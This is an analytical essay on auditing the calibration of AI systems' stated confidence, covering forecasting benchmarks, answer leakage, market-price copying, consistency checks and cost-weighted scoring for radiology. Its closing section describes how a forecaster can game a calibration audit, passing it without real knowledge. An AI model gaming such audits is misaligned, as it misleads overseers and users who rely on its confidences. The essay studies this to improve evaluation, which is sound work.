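An auditor can check a claim about someone's biography as soon as the model makes it, but she can't label a forecast until the outcome is known. She must either wait or use past events and keep the outcomes from the model. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nel, 2025) uses past events. Its test, KalshiBench, consists of questions from Kalshi, a regulated US exchange where people bet on yes-or-no questions about the future. Nel took 1 October 2025 as the latest training cutoff of the five models tested, kept those of 1,531 questions that closed after that date, and drew 300 at random. The answer was yes for 40% of the 300.

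Each model answered yes or no and gave its confidence as a number from 0 to 100. The table's last column is mean confidence minus accuracy, in percentage points.

| Model | Brier score | ECE | Mean confidence | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.227 | 0.120 | 73.8% | 69.3% | +4.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.339 | 0.284 | 73.7% | 64.3% | +9.4 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.346 | 0.297 | 81.7% | 65.7% | +16.0 |
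| Kimi-K2 | 0.347 | 0.298 | 79.4% | 67.1% | +12.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.433 | 0.395 | 80.1% | 65.3% | +14.8 |

Forecasting 40% every time would have scored 0.24. Only Claude did better, by about 0.014, which is roughly one standard error.

The other four models' Brier scores and ECEs are probably too high, because the test scored every confidence as the probability of "yes", while these models were probably rating whichever answer they chose. The prompt asked how confident the model was that the answer was "yes", but it also told the model that if it was 70% confident it should be correct about 70% of the time, which sounds like confidence in the chosen answer. GPT-5.2 answered "no" 231 times, yet only one of its 300 confidences was below 50. If it was rating its own answers, a correct and confident "no" would count as a confident error. DeepSeek, Qwen3 and Kimi show the same mismatch, but Claude's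 confidences mostly agree with its answers.

The gap in the last column avoids this problem, because the mean confidence counts both 5% and 95% as 95%. By this measure all five models were still overconfident, but much less so. Nel reports that when GPT-5.2 was more than 90% confident, 27.7% of its answers were wrong. Combining the error rates at the different confidence levels gives GPT-5.2 a Brier score of roughly 0.25 and an ECE of roughly 0.15. Nel concludes, mainly from GPT-5.2's poor scores, that extended reasoning worsens calibration. The three models described as using extended reasoning have the three largest gaps, but we can't tell from five models, each from a different company, whether reasoning is the cause.

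The results by topic are even less informative because the sample had only one question on science and technology, three on social topics and four on economics. Claude got the science question wrong and all three social questions right, but these results are almost no evidence of its calibration on either topic.

Nel also compares the models with superforecasters, people with an exceptional record in forecasting tournaments. Nel gives their typical Brier score as 0.15 to 0.20 and their ECE as about 0.03 to 0.05, citing Philip Tetlock and Dan Gardner's book *Superforecasting* for the Brier scores but no source for the ECE. The book came out in 2015, so its scores can't come from these 2025 questions. A fair comparison would score people and models on the same questions with the same version of the Brier formula.

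### Newer models with access to the news

*Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (Wang, Wang and Deng, 2026) tested more recent models on FABench, a set of 287 questions about events after 1 July 2026. The models could search a news archive and the web, but only for material published before that date. The table shows the published scores converted to Brier scores.

| Model | Without search | With search |
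|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.209 | 0.173 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0.214 | 0.176 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 0.216 | 0.180 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.202 | 0.181 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.236 | 0.183 |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.219 | 0.192 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.227 | 0.205 |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 0.247 | 0.233 |

The answer to 62% of the questions was yes, so a constant forecast of 62% would have scored 0.236. GPT-6 Astra with search improved on that by 27%, and Claude Opus 5.5 without search by 14%. On KalshiBench, Claude Opus 4.5 improved on the corresponding constant forecast by 6%. The two sets of questions are different, so these percentages are only a rough guide to progress.

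Models with nearly the same Brier score could differ widely in calibration. With search, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 0.181 and GPT-6 Astra 0.173, but Claude's ECE was 0.110 and Astra's was 0.058. A perfectly calibrated system making 287 forecasts, spread evenly over ten bands, would average an ECE of about 0.059 by chance, so Astra's figure is not evidence of miscalibration, but Claude's is nearly twice the chance level. Search improved Qwen3.6-35B's Brier score but raised its ECE from 0.125 to 0.139.

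ForecastBench is a continually updated benchmark on which superforecasters and members of the public have answered the same questions as language models. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) tests a system that averages ten forecasts from a language model with access to news, searches further to resolve disagreements, and then adjusts the result. On 498 ForecastBench questions, the system's Brier score was 0.108. The difference from the superforecasters' median forecasts, which scored 0.111, was not statistically significant. The public's median forecasts scored 0.145. On 1,610 questions from a busier prediction market, the system scored 0.126 and the market price 0.111.

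These models' forecasts were too close to 50%, the opposite of the fault on KalshiBench. Averaging may have contributed, since the average of ten forecasts is never more extreme than the most extreme of them. Alur and colleagues corrected this with the same formula that Mandel and Barnes applied to intelligence forecasts, using an exponent of 1.73 instead of 2.2. In a test without the extra search, the correction lowered the Brier score from 0.114 to 0.108. The whole improvement came from better calibration, because the formula preserves the order of the forecasts and so leaves resolution unchanged.

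### One event can settle many forecasts

A single central bank decision can settle questions about interest rates, the currency and bank shares, so forecasts on those questions may not be independent. Suppose a calibrated system makes 100 forecasts at 80%. If they are independent, the standard error of the share that come true is 4 points, and the chance that 60 or fewer come true is below one in 100,000. If they instead depend on ten independent events, each of which decides ten forecasts the same way, the standard error is 12.6 points and the chance of 60 or fewer is 12%. An auditor who treated all 100 forecasts as independent would then have a 12% chance of wrongly concluding that the system is grossly overconfident.

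The 1,610 market questions in the study by Alur and colleagues come from only 322 markets, because the researchers asked about each market on five dates. The five forecasts for each market share one outcome. Later forecasts add some information because the news changes between dates, but the full set may provide little more evidence about calibration than 322 independent questions would, or even less if several markets depended on the same event.

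Wang and colleagues limited this problem by allowing one main question per family of events. But all 287 questions start on the same day, and some cover the earnings of 45 large companies and the prices of 20 market instruments. A strong summer for the economy could have pushed many of those outcomes in the same direction. The researchers have also built a second set of questions from another date, which helps more than adding questions from the same summer.

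Linked questions can also hide errors. Suppose exactly one of five candidates will win an election, and an auditor asks an AI system for each candidate's chance of winning. If the five probabilities add up to 100%, they average 20%, and one claim in five comes true. The calibration gap is therefore zero whoever wins, even if the system gave the winner a 1% chance. To test calibration here, the auditor needs to use many elections and check each confidence band separately.

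### Questions that settle early are not typical

A question about whether an event will happen by a deadline can settle as "yes" on any day before the deadline, but it usually can't settle as "no" until the deadline passes. Suppose that on 1 July a system gives each of 100 events a 40% chance of happening by the end of the year, and that 40 of them do, 20 of those by the end of September. An auditor who checks the settled questions at the end of September finds 20 forecasts of 40%, all of which came true. The system seems underconfident by 60 percentage points, but at the end of the year it is perfectly calibrated on these 100 questions.

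FABench is open to this bias. Some of its questions had deadlines 184 days after 1 July, but the set includes only questions whose outcomes were known by mid-September, about 78 days after 1 July. A question with a deadline after mid-September could therefore qualify only if something settled it early. Wang and colleagues do not report how many such questions there are. They can't be the majority, because half of the deadlines were within 62 days, but they may have raised the share of "yes" outcomes.

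Questions that settle quickly may also be unusually easy or hard. Alur and colleagues had their system forecast open markets in August 2025 and scored the 64 that closed within days. With search, it had a Brier score of 0.100, against 0.111 for the market price. Without search, it scored 0.361, much worse than answering 50% every time. Markets that close so soon may often involve something that has just happened, and a model without search has no access to news of it. Its score on them is a poor guide to its performance on questions that stay open for months.

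Selecting questions by when they settled breaks Dawid's condition that the decision to include a forecast may depend only on what was known when the forecast was made. To avoid the bias, the auditor can select questions by their deadline. If she scores the forecasts in mid-September, she includes all questions with deadlines before then and no others, even if the outcomes of some later questions are already known.

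### Tests on past events can leak the answer

An auditor who uses past events doesn't have to wait for the outcomes, but the model may have learned them in training. Nel lists October 2025 as the training cutoff for GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek, and the questions start closing just after 1 October. If the training data ran to the end of that month, it could include some outcomes. The models' modest scores suggest that they had not learned many of them.

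Search can also leak later information to the model. A page with an old date may have been updated since, and even a query such as "Google stock price analysis" can return an article that gives the later price. Alur and colleagues used a judge model to look for such leaks and estimated that about 1.65% of search results contained one. When they removed every flagged response, the Brier score rose only from 0.1159 to 0.1161. This small change is reassuring but not conclusive, because the judge found 16 leaks and missed nine in a hand-checked sample of 502 search records. More than a third of leaks could therefore remain after the removal.

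Wang and colleagues have a stronger safeguard. Their archive of about 20 million news pages can't include later news because a web crawler saved the pages before 1 July 2026. Searching only this archive gave the models about four fifths of the improvement they got from searching the archive and the web together. A judge model that was given neither the question nor the answer withheld 16% of web pages because they contained later information. Web search alone did slightly better than the archive alone for all eight models. Some of that lead could come from leaks the judge missed, and some from useful pages the archive lacks.

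The outcome can also influence which questions the auditor asks. In FABench, language models wrote most of the questions after the events, searching the open web for some domains. A model that wrote a question may therefore have seen the answer, even though the forecasting model never does. The questions based on scheduled releases are safer, because a fixed rule sets the threshold from figures published before the forecast date.

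### A system may copy the market price

A system that finds the current price on a prediction market can repeat it as its own forecast. If the market is well calibrated, the system will look well calibrated too, but its calibration won't carry over to questions without a market. Alur and colleagues point out that the best earlier language model on ForecastBench had a Brier score of 0.109 on market questions, even though its prompt included the market price. The price alone scored 0.096, so the model would have done better by copying it. Their own system scored 0.085 without the price and 0.075 with it.

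An auditor can hide the price, as Wang and colleagues did by blocking 14 prediction-market sites, or she can score each forecast relative to it. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026), in *Foresight Arena*, subtract the system's penalty from the market's. If $b$ is the market price, $p$ the system's forecast and $y$ the outcome, the score is

$$\delta = (b-y)^2-(p-y)^2$$

A system that copies the market price always scores zero. If the market price is 60% and the system's forecast is 80%, the system scores 0.12 if the event happens and −0.28 if it doesn't. When the true probability is 80%, its average score is 0.04.

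Small advantages take many forecasts to establish. If the event has probability $q$, the variance of the score is

$$\operatorname{Var}(\delta)=4q(1-q)(b-p)^2$$

because $\delta$ equals $b^2-p^2-2y(b-p)$ and only $y$ is random. The standard deviation in the example is therefore 0.16, four times the average gain. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov calculate that if a system typically differs from the market by 15 points, detecting an average advantage of 0.02 in 80% of audits takes about 350 forecasts. That assumes independence, so forecasts that share events require more.

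FABench had 54 questions with a market price. With search, six of the eight models scored close to the market, and the best three were slightly ahead of it. The leader was ahead by 2.7 points on the benchmark's own scale, or about 0.02 in Brier score. By the formula above, a test with 54 forecasts can reliably detect only an advantage of about 0.05 or more, so the result is consistent with the models being no better than the market.

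### Consistency checks for claims that are never settled

An auditor can't check some claims against an outcome. A user may ask whether a planned shop will succeed and then not open it, or never report what happened. The auditor can still check whether the system's probabilities are consistent with each other. If success and failure are the only possibilities, a system that gives success 70% and failure 15% must be wrong about at least one of them, because the two should total 100%.

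Cho and Koshiyama (2026), in *OptimismBench*, applied this check to 16 models. They wrote 60 short scenarios, such as a student preparing for an exam or a clothing shop adding online sales, and asked for the probability of success and the probability of failure in separate prompts. They asked eleven of the models each question ten times and the other five models five times. Their measure, *skew*, is the sum of the two probabilities minus 100%. They call a model with positive skew optimistic and one with negative skew pessimistic. The table gives average skews in percentage points.

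| Model | Skew | Model | Skew |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7-flash | +16.6 | Mistral Small | +9.6 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | +13.1 | GPT-OSS-120B | +6.3 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | +13.1 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | +6.1 |
| Mistral Large | +12.2 | Gemini Flash 3 | +5.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | +11.2 | GLM-4.5-Air | +5.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | +10.3 | Gemini Pro 3.1 | +4.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | +10.0 | Claude Opus 4.6 | −5.1 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | +9.6 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −7.7 |

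All 16 skews are statistically significant. When a scenario stated the probability outright, such as an admission rate of 25%, the models repeated it correctly and the skew disappeared. The direction of the skew stayed the same when the researchers varied the prompt or asked in other languages. Across 17 models and six languages, skew varied nearly five times as much between models as between languages.

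However, "optimistic" is the wrong word for what the measure detects. An optimist overestimates success and underestimates failure, and these errors cancel in the sum. The example of 70% and 15%, which Cho and Koshiyama use to introduce the problem, has a skew of −15 and would count as pessimistic. For six models, they also report the two averages separately:

| Model | Average for success | Average for failure |
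|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 57.3% | 55.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 54.2% | 55.5% |
| Gemini Flash 3 | 53.8% | 51.2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 49.8% | 56.4% |
| Gemini Pro 3.1 | 48.1% | 55.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 43.4% | 48.9% |

Haiku 4.5 counts as optimistic although it gave failure a higher probability than success. GPT-5.4-mini gave both success and failure more than 50%. A positive skew therefore means that a model tends to give too high a probability to whichever outcome is in the question, good or bad. Nobody knows how many of these invented projects would have succeeded, so the averages can't show whether a model overestimated their chances of success.

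The skew does prove miscalibration, even without outcomes. Let $s_i$ and $f_i$ be the probabilities given to success and failure in scenario $i$, and let $y_i$ be 1 for success and 0 for failure. The calibration gap for the success claims plus the gap for the failure claims is

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_i (s_i-y_i)+\frac{1}{N}\sum_i \bigl(f_i-(1-y_i)\bigr)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_i (s_i+f_i)-1$$

The outcomes cancel, leaving the average skew. A system can be calibrated on both kinds of claim only if this average is zero. GLM-4.7-flash had a skew of 16.6 points, so it was overconfident by half of that, 8.3 points, over its claims about success and failure together, however the scenarios would have turned out.

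An inconsistent pair of probabilities also scores worse than necessary. If a system gives the project a 70% chance of success and a 15% chance of failure, adding half of the missing 15 points to each gives 77.5% and 22.5%. This lowers the sum of the two Brier penalties from 0.1125 to 0.10125 if the project succeeds, and from 1.2125 to 1.20125 if it fails. The improvement is 0.01125 either way, so the system can make it without knowing anything more about the project.

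Other checks work on the same principle. The probability that two things both happen can't exceed the probability of either one. Five of the models broke this rule in 0 to 10% of the English tests. They did worse when the researchers added evidence step by step, which should move the probability in one direction. The probability moved the wrong way in 28 to 33% of these English tests.

A system can pass all of these checks and still be miscalibrated, because the checks compare its probabilities only with one another, not with outcomes. For example, a system that gives every project an 80% chance of success and a 20% chance of failure has a skew of zero. If 40% of the projects succeed, its probabilities are 40 points too high for success and 40 points too low for failure.

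## Weighing errors by their cost: AI diagnoses of radiology images

Overstating a probability by 40 points does little harm if the claim is about an imaginary shop, but could delay treatment if it is about a brain scan. The calibration gap and the ECE count both errors equally. RadLE 2.0 (July 2026), a test of AI systems on radiology cases, instead awards and deducts points according to the system's confidence in each answer. The CRASH Lab at Ashoka University in India developed it as the second version of "Radiology's Last Exam".

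The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong* describes a test in which 16 models diagnosed 200 cases and rated their confidence in each diagnosis from 0 to 4. A correct diagnosis at high confidence earned full points, a wrong one at high confidence lost the same number, and answering "I don't know" scored zero. Radiologists scored 988.7 of a possible 2,000 points, and the best model, Claude Fable 5, scored 758. Gemini 3 Pro had the highest share of correct diagnoses among the models, close to the radiologists' share, but scored lower than Claude Fable 5.

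The maximum is 10 points per case, so very different systems could score about 760. One could answer every case at full confidence, diagnosing 138 patients correctly and misdiagnosing 62. Another could get the same score with no misdiagnoses by diagnosing 76 cases correctly and declining the other 124.

Chance also affects these totals. The standard error for the system that answered everything would be about 130 points, so the radiologists' lead of 231 points over the best model is less than two standard errors, even before allowing for variation in the radiologists' own score. The comparison is somewhat more precise than this because everyone read the same cases. The first version of the test had only 50 cases. In *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)*, Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues (2025) reported that Gemini scored 51% on these cases and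 trainees scored 45%, a difference of three cases. They deliberately chose difficult cases, so the results provide little evidence about performance on routine scans.

### Whether the rule rewards honest confidence

To test whether the rule is proper, so that honesty gives the best expected score, suppose a diagnosis has a 60% chance of being right. Stating it with full confidence has an expected score of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 points, while "I don't know" scores zero. If the middle levels also lose as much as they gain, say 5 points, they have an expected score of only 1 point. In general, a level that gains or loses $a$ points has an expected score of

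$$qa-(1-q)a=a(2q-1)$$

where $q$ is the chance of being right. For any $q$ above 50%, this is highest at the level with the most points at stake. A system would do best to claim full confidence in every diagnosis that is more likely right than wrong, and to decline the rest. The rule would not be proper, because the middle levels would never be the best choice.

Whether this is true of RadLE 2.0 depends on the points for the lower levels, which The Decoder's article does not give. The lab has announced a full publication. Even if full confidence gains and loses the same number of points, a middle level is the best choice for some diagnoses if a right answer there gains more than a wrong one loses. For example, if a right answer gained 8 points and a wrong one lost 4, a diagnosis with a 60% chance of being right would have an expected score of 3.2 points at that level, compared with 2 at full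 confidence. Full confidence would be better only if the chance of being right were above 75%.

The Decoder reports that, according to the research team, several models would have scored much better if they had declined more often. If a model would answer with full confidence, declining gives it a better expected score whenever its chance of being right is below 50%. Open-weight models and models trained for medicine attempted nearly every case and were often wrong, usually with high confidence.

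### The confidence at which acting pays

A rule that rewards honest confidence can be built from the decisions people make with it. Suppose acting on a claim gains $G$ if the claim is true and loses $L$ if it is false, both compared with not acting. If the claim has probability $p$, acting pays on average when

$$pG-(1-p)L\ge 0, \qquad\text{that is, when}\qquad p\ge\frac{L}{G+L}$$

Acting on a claim is worthwhile on average only if its chance of being right reaches an *action threshold*, which depends on the gain if the claim is right and the loss if it is wrong. The threshold is 50% if the loss equals the gain, 90% if the loss is nine times the gain, and 99% if it is 99 times the gain. Suppose a hospital can rely on an AI diagnosis instead of paying one unit for a radiologist's reading. A right diagnosis saves that unit. A wrong one also saves it but does 50 units of harm, for a net loss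 of 49, so relying on the AI is worthwhile only if the diagnosis has at least a 98% chance of being right.

Systems with the same ECE can therefore do different amounts of harm. Suppose a user loses nine times as much by acting on a false claim as they gain by acting on a true one, so they act only when confidence is above 90%. Two systems are each 10 points overconfident. The first assigns its claims 70% confidence and is right 60% of the time. The user doesn't act on these claims, and wouldn't if the system were calibrated, so the error does no harm. The second assigns 95% confidence and is right 85% of the time. The user acts on its claims and loses an average of 0.5 units per claim (0.85 × 1 − 0.15 × 9). A user with a 50% threshold would rightly act on both systems' claims, and neither error would harm that user.

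One could make RadLE's scale proper by giving each confidence level its own action threshold. In the version below, the thresholds are 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and 4/5, where the odds of being right are 1, 2, 3 and 4 to 1. Each step up in confidence adds 2.5 points for a right answer, so the added loss for a wrong answer is 2.5 points times those odds, or 2.5, 5, 7.5 and 10 points.

| Answer | If right | If wrong | Best when the chance of being right is |
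|---|---|---|---|
| "I don't know" | 0 | 0 | below 50% |
| Level 1 | +2.5 | −2.5 | 50 to 67% |
| Level 2 | +5 | −7.5 | 67 to 75% |
| Level 3 | +7.5 | −15 | 75 to 80% |
| Level 4 | +10 | −25 | above 80% |

Each step up in confidence raises the expected score only if the chance of being right is above that step's threshold, so the best level is the highest one whose threshold the diagnosis passes. A diagnosis with a 60% chance of being right has an expected score of 0.5 points at level 1 and −4 points at full confidence. If level 4 should mean a chance of at least 95%, or odds of 19 to 1, the last step has to add 47.5 points to the loss for a wrong diagnosis instead of 10.

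### Averaging over users with different thresholds

The same method works for confidences that can take any value. Wu, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026), in *A Decision-Theoretic Approach to Evaluating Large Language Model Confidence*, imagine users with every action threshold $t$ from 0 to 1. Each user gains 1 from acting on a right answer and loses $t/(1-t)$ from acting on a wrong one, and acts if the stated confidence $s$ is at least $t$. The *Behavioral Alignment Score* (BAS) averages the results over all thresholds. For a right answer this gives $s$, and for a wrong one

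$$-\int_0^s \frac{t}{1-t}\,dt = s+\ln(1-s)$$

Higher scores are better. If the answer has probability $p$ of being right, the expected score is $s+(1-p)\ln(1-s)$. Its derivative is $1-(1-p)/(1-s)$, which is zero at $s=p$, so the score is proper.

| Stated confidence | Score if right | Score if wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.60 | −0.32 |
| 90% | 0.90 | −1.40 |
| 99% | 0.99 | −3.62 |
| 99.9% | 0.999 | −5.91 |

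Raising the confidence from 90% to 99.9% adds 0.1 to the score for a right answer and subtracts 4.5 from the score for a wrong one. The ECE grows only in proportion to the gap between confidence and accuracy. *Confidence Reasoning Graphs* (2026), which applies BAS to AI agents, points out that one failure at near-certain confidence can dominate the average. The penalty for a wrong answer at exactly 100% confidence is infinite, so an auditor has to cap the confidences, and the choice of cap can change the result substantially.

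Wu and colleagues asked twelve models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, for answers and confidences on three tests: SimpleQA (short factual questions), MedQA (medical exam questions) and AIME (competition mathematics). Two of the models had similar ECEs on SimpleQA and AIME but very different values of BAS:

| Test | Model | ECE | BAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | Llama 3.3 | 68.1% | −2.97 |
| SimpleQA | Mistral Medium | 68.8% | −1.26 |
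| AIME | Llama 3.3 | 52.8% | −3.81 |
| AIME | Mistral Medium | 54.8% | −1.42 |

On SimpleQA, the models were also almost equally good at giving right answers more confidence than wrong ones. The difference arose because Llama gave more wrong answers with close to 100% confidence. On AIME, Llama was also worse at separating right answers from wrong ones, which accounts for part of the difference.

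Ignoring a system scores zero, so a negative BAS means that the imagined users would on average have done better without it. All twelve models had negative scores on SimpleQA. Remapping Llama's confidences with isotonic regression raised its score from −2.97 to 0.02, which is barely better than ignoring the system. A system that is right 20% of the time and reports 20% confidence every time would also score 0.02.

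The heavy penalty for confident errors depends on how BAS scales the stakes. Every user gains the same amount from a right answer, so a user with a 99% threshold can lose 99 times as much as one with a 50% threshold. If the gain is instead $1-t$ and the loss is $t$, the two always add up to 1, and averaging over the thresholds gives

$$\tfrac{1}{2}y-\tfrac{1}{2}(s-y)^2$$

where $y$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The first term doesn't depend on the confidence, and the second is half the Brier penalty. BAS and the Brier score therefore both reward honesty, but BAS gives much more weight to users for whom errors are expensive. In the tests by Wu and colleagues, BAS correlated strongly with the logarithmic score, so an auditor who already reports that score may learn little more from BAS.

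### Brain scans on which no threshold was strict enough

An action threshold helps only if answers above it are reliable enough. Sabbaghziarani, Ghazvinian and colleagues (2026), in *Answer or Defer?*, tested this for eight open-weight models on 3,888 brain MRI slices. Of these, 1,206 came from 150 patients who had been treated for glioma, a type of brain tumour, and the rest from 100 healthy volunteers. The models classified each slice by whether it showed a tumour or gross abnormality, and gave a confidence level. For each model, the researchers then looked for a confidence level above which at most 5% of answers were wrong.

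On the patients' slices, no confidence cut-off kept any model's errors to 5%, even when the cut-off was chosen after seeing the outcomes. If a wrong answer did 19 times as much harm as a right one did good, acting on the answers above any cut-off would have done more harm than good. With a limit of 10% errors, Gemma-4-12B could have handled 24.4% of the slices and every other model at most 2.5%.

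Recalibration would not have helped, because any remapping that keeps the confidences in the same order also keeps the same answers at the top. Gemma's confidence reflected which answer it gave much more than whether the answer was right. It averaged 97% for both correct and false reports of a tumour, and 90.5% for both correct and false all-clears.

Some models' results looked much better on the healthy volunteers. InternVL2.5-8B correctly cleared 95.7% of their slices, so it met the 5% error limit without declining to judge any. Yet it detected only 42% of the abnormal slices from patients. A hospital that tested it mainly on healthy people would see few errors and miss the ones that matter most. The comparison is imperfect because the two sets of images were prepared differently and no expert had read the volunteers' slices individually.

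### Weighting claims by what is at stake

An auditor who can't specify every user's gains and losses can still give more weight to claims with higher stakes. If $w_i$ is the weight of claim $i$, the *cost-weighted calibration gap* is

$$\text{gap}_w=\frac{\sum_i w_i(p_i-y_i)}{\sum_i w_i}$$

The earlier system that made 1,000 claims at 80% had a calibration gap of zero, although only 60 of its 100 critical claims were true. If each critical claim has a weight of 50 and each of the 900 routine claims a weight of 1, the weighted gap is

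$$\frac{900\times(-0.0222)+100\times 50\times 0.20}{900+5{,}000}\approx 0.166$$

or 16.6 points of overconfidence.

Unequal weights also make the result less precise, because a few claims largely determine it. If the differences $p_i-y_i$ are independent and equally variable, the weighted average is as precise as an ordinary average over

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

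claims. In the example, this *effective sample size* is $5{,}900^2/250{,}900$, or about 139. The 1,000 labels give hardly more information about the weighted gap than the 100 critical claims would alone.

The table shows how the result depends on the weight of the critical claims. The last column gives the standard error for a calibrated system.

| Weight of a critical claim | Weighted gap | Effective sample size | Standard error |
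|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1,000 | 1.3 points |
| 10 | 9.5 points | 331 | 2.2 points |
| 50 | 16.6 points | 139 | 3.4 points |
| 500 | 19.6 points | 104 | 3.9 points |

People may disagree about whether a critical error is 10 or 500 times as bad as a routine one, but the system is clearly overconfident at either weight. Publishing results for several weights lets readers use the one closest to their own judgment.

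If the auditor can draw from a larger population, she can avoid the loss of precision by sampling each group in proportion to its total weight. At a weight of 50 each, critical claims hold about 85% of the total weight, so they should get about 85% of the labels. She would then need 139 labels, 118 for critical claims and 21 for routine ones, to match the precision of 1,000 labels drawn without regard to the stakes.

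Each claim's weight should reflect what was at stake before anyone knew whether the claim was true, and must not depend on the outcome. Counting each false claim five times because errors are harmful makes even a calibrated system look overconfident. If 80 of 100 claims made with 80% confidence are true, giving the 20 false ones a weight of 5 lowers the weighted share of true claims to 80/180, or 44%. The greater harm from a false claim should instead be reflected in the threshold for acting on a claim.

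### What confident errors leave out

Another shortcut is to count only the errors that a system makes with high confidence. Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, gave AI agents from six companies a folder of invented financial documents and asked them 41 questions in each of three runs. In the harder version of the test, the folder also contained many irrelevant documents. The agents gave a numerical confidence for 167 wrong answers, and in 120 of these (72%) the confidence was at least 80.

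The share of errors made with at least 80% confidence does not measure calibration on its own, because it leaves out the correct claims. Suppose a calibrated system makes 900 claims at 95% confidence and 20 at 50%. About 45 of the first group and 10 of the second will be false, so 82% of its errors will be above the 80% threshold. Another system could assign 60% confidence to every claim and be right only 20% of the time. It would be overconfident by 40 points, yet none of its errors would reach the threshold.

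An auditor needs to know how many of the confident answers were wrong. According to Sánchez's published counts, the agents gave 659 answers with a confidence of at least 80%, and 539 of them (81.8%) were right. Their average confidence was 94.7%, so they were overconfident by about 13 points. The table gives the same calculation for each model.

| Model | Share of errors stated at 80 or above | Mean confidence of answers at 80 or above | Accuracy of those answers | Gap in points |
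|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 24 of 26 (92%) | 98.1% | 80.2% | +17.9 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 18 of 23 (78%) | 91.5% | 83.2% | +8.4 |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | 25 of 32 (78%) | 96.1% | 78.4% | +17.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 22 of 31 (71%) | 98.7% | 79.0% | +19.7 |
| GLM-5.3 | 16 of 23 (70%) | 91.4% | 85.5% | +5.9 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 15 of 32 (47%) | 91.7% | 85.0% | +6.7 |

Gemini and GLM had almost the same share of confident errors, but Gemini's calibration gap was more than three times as large as GLM's. If all the agents had been perfectly calibrated at the confidences they stated, about 56% of their errors would still have had a confidence of 80 or above, but there would have been about 35 such errors instead of 120.

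An average confidence of 94.7% implies that relying on these answers is worthwhile as long as the harm from a wrong answer is less than about 18 times the benefit of a right one. At the agents' actual accuracy, that limit falls to about 4.5 times.

The grading makes these figures uncertain. Sánchez's program marked some right answers wrong because they used a different date format or abbreviation, and a provisional automated regrading lowered the 72% to about 50%. A more limited correction for equivalent wording changed 46 answers from wrong to right across both versions of the test. Even if all 46 were among the 659 confident answers, the accuracy of those 659 would be 89%, still 6 points below their average confidence, though the broader regrading could narrow the gap further. The 659 answers are also much weaker evidence than 659 independent claims would be, because they came from only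 41 questions, two of them defective, and the models tended to fail on the same ones.

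## Passing a calibration audit without being reliable: forecasters that game the test

The agents in Sánchez's test had nothing to gain from a good calibration record. But if developers choose or train systems by their calibration results, a system can end up passing the audit without its confidences becoming more useful.

The signed gap is the easiest measure to satisfy. *In Defense of Defensive Forecasting* (Perdomo and Recht, 2025) discusses a forecaster who predicts whether a basketball player will make each free throw. The forecaster says 0% for the first throw, then 100% after each hit and 0% after each miss. The forecasts add up to the number of hits before the last throw, so the gap over $n$ throws is at most $1/n$. After 100 throws, it is at most 1 percentage point however the player shoots, even though the forecaster knows nothing about basketball.

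A reliability diagram would show that this forecaster is miscalibrated. If the player randomly hits half of his throws, only half of the claims at 100% come true, and the expected calibration error (ECE) is about 50 percentage points. Passing a calibration test at every confidence level seems to require some knowledge of the player.

### Calibration without knowledge

Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra proved in 1998 that a forecaster can be calibrated without knowing anything about what it forecasts. Suppose a forecaster states a probability of rain each day and then sees whether it rained. If it can choose its forecasts partly at random, it can become calibrated in the long run on every possible sequence of wet and dry days. Hart (2022) reports in *Calibrated Forecasts* that the two had written up the result by 1991, but several journals rejected it because it "cannot be true".

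The random choice is essential because if past outcomes fully determine each forecast, someone who knows the method can construct a sequence that defeats it. *A game-theoretic version of Oakes' example for randomized forecasting* (V'yugin, 2008) credits the idea to D. Oakes. In one such sequence, it rains whenever the forecast is below 50% and stays dry otherwise. Every forecast is wrong by at least 50 percentage points. The errors at any one confidence level all have the same sign, so they don't cancel out, and the ECE is also at least 50 points. A guarantee that covers every sequence has to cover this one, even though real weather doesn't respond to forecasts.

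Hart's proof that a forecaster can pass the calibration test by randomizing treats the problem as a game against a "rainmaker", who chooses the weather each day. The rainmaker may know the forecaster's method and past forecasts, but not the result of that day's random draw.

1. Suppose the forecaster knew the rainmaker's strategy. It could then calculate the probability of rain each day and announce it, rounded to one of a fixed set of values. Over enough days, the share of rainy days at each value would be close to that value.

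2. The number of days and the set of forecasts are finite, so von Neumann's minimax theorem applies. If the forecaster has a good reply to each strategy of the rainmaker, it also has a single randomized strategy that does equally well, on average, against all of them.

Hart shows that $N^3$ days are enough for an expected ECE of at most $1/N$. So 1,000 days are enough for 10 percentage points, 8,000 for 5 and 125,000 for 2.

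### How to do it

The minimax theorem proves that a strategy exists but doesn't provide one. *Faster online calibration without randomization* (Gupta and Ramdas, 2022) describes a simple method that Foster published in 1999. The forecaster divides the range from 0 to 100% into, say, ten bands and always states the midpoint of one of them. It records how many claims in each band came true.

If the share of true claims in some band lies within that band, or the band is still unused, the forecaster states its midpoint. Otherwise it finds two neighbouring bands, the lower with too many true claims and the upper with too few, and states one of the two midpoints at random. Such a pair must exist because the lowest band can't have too few true claims and the highest can't have too many, so the bands must switch from too many to too few somewhere in between.

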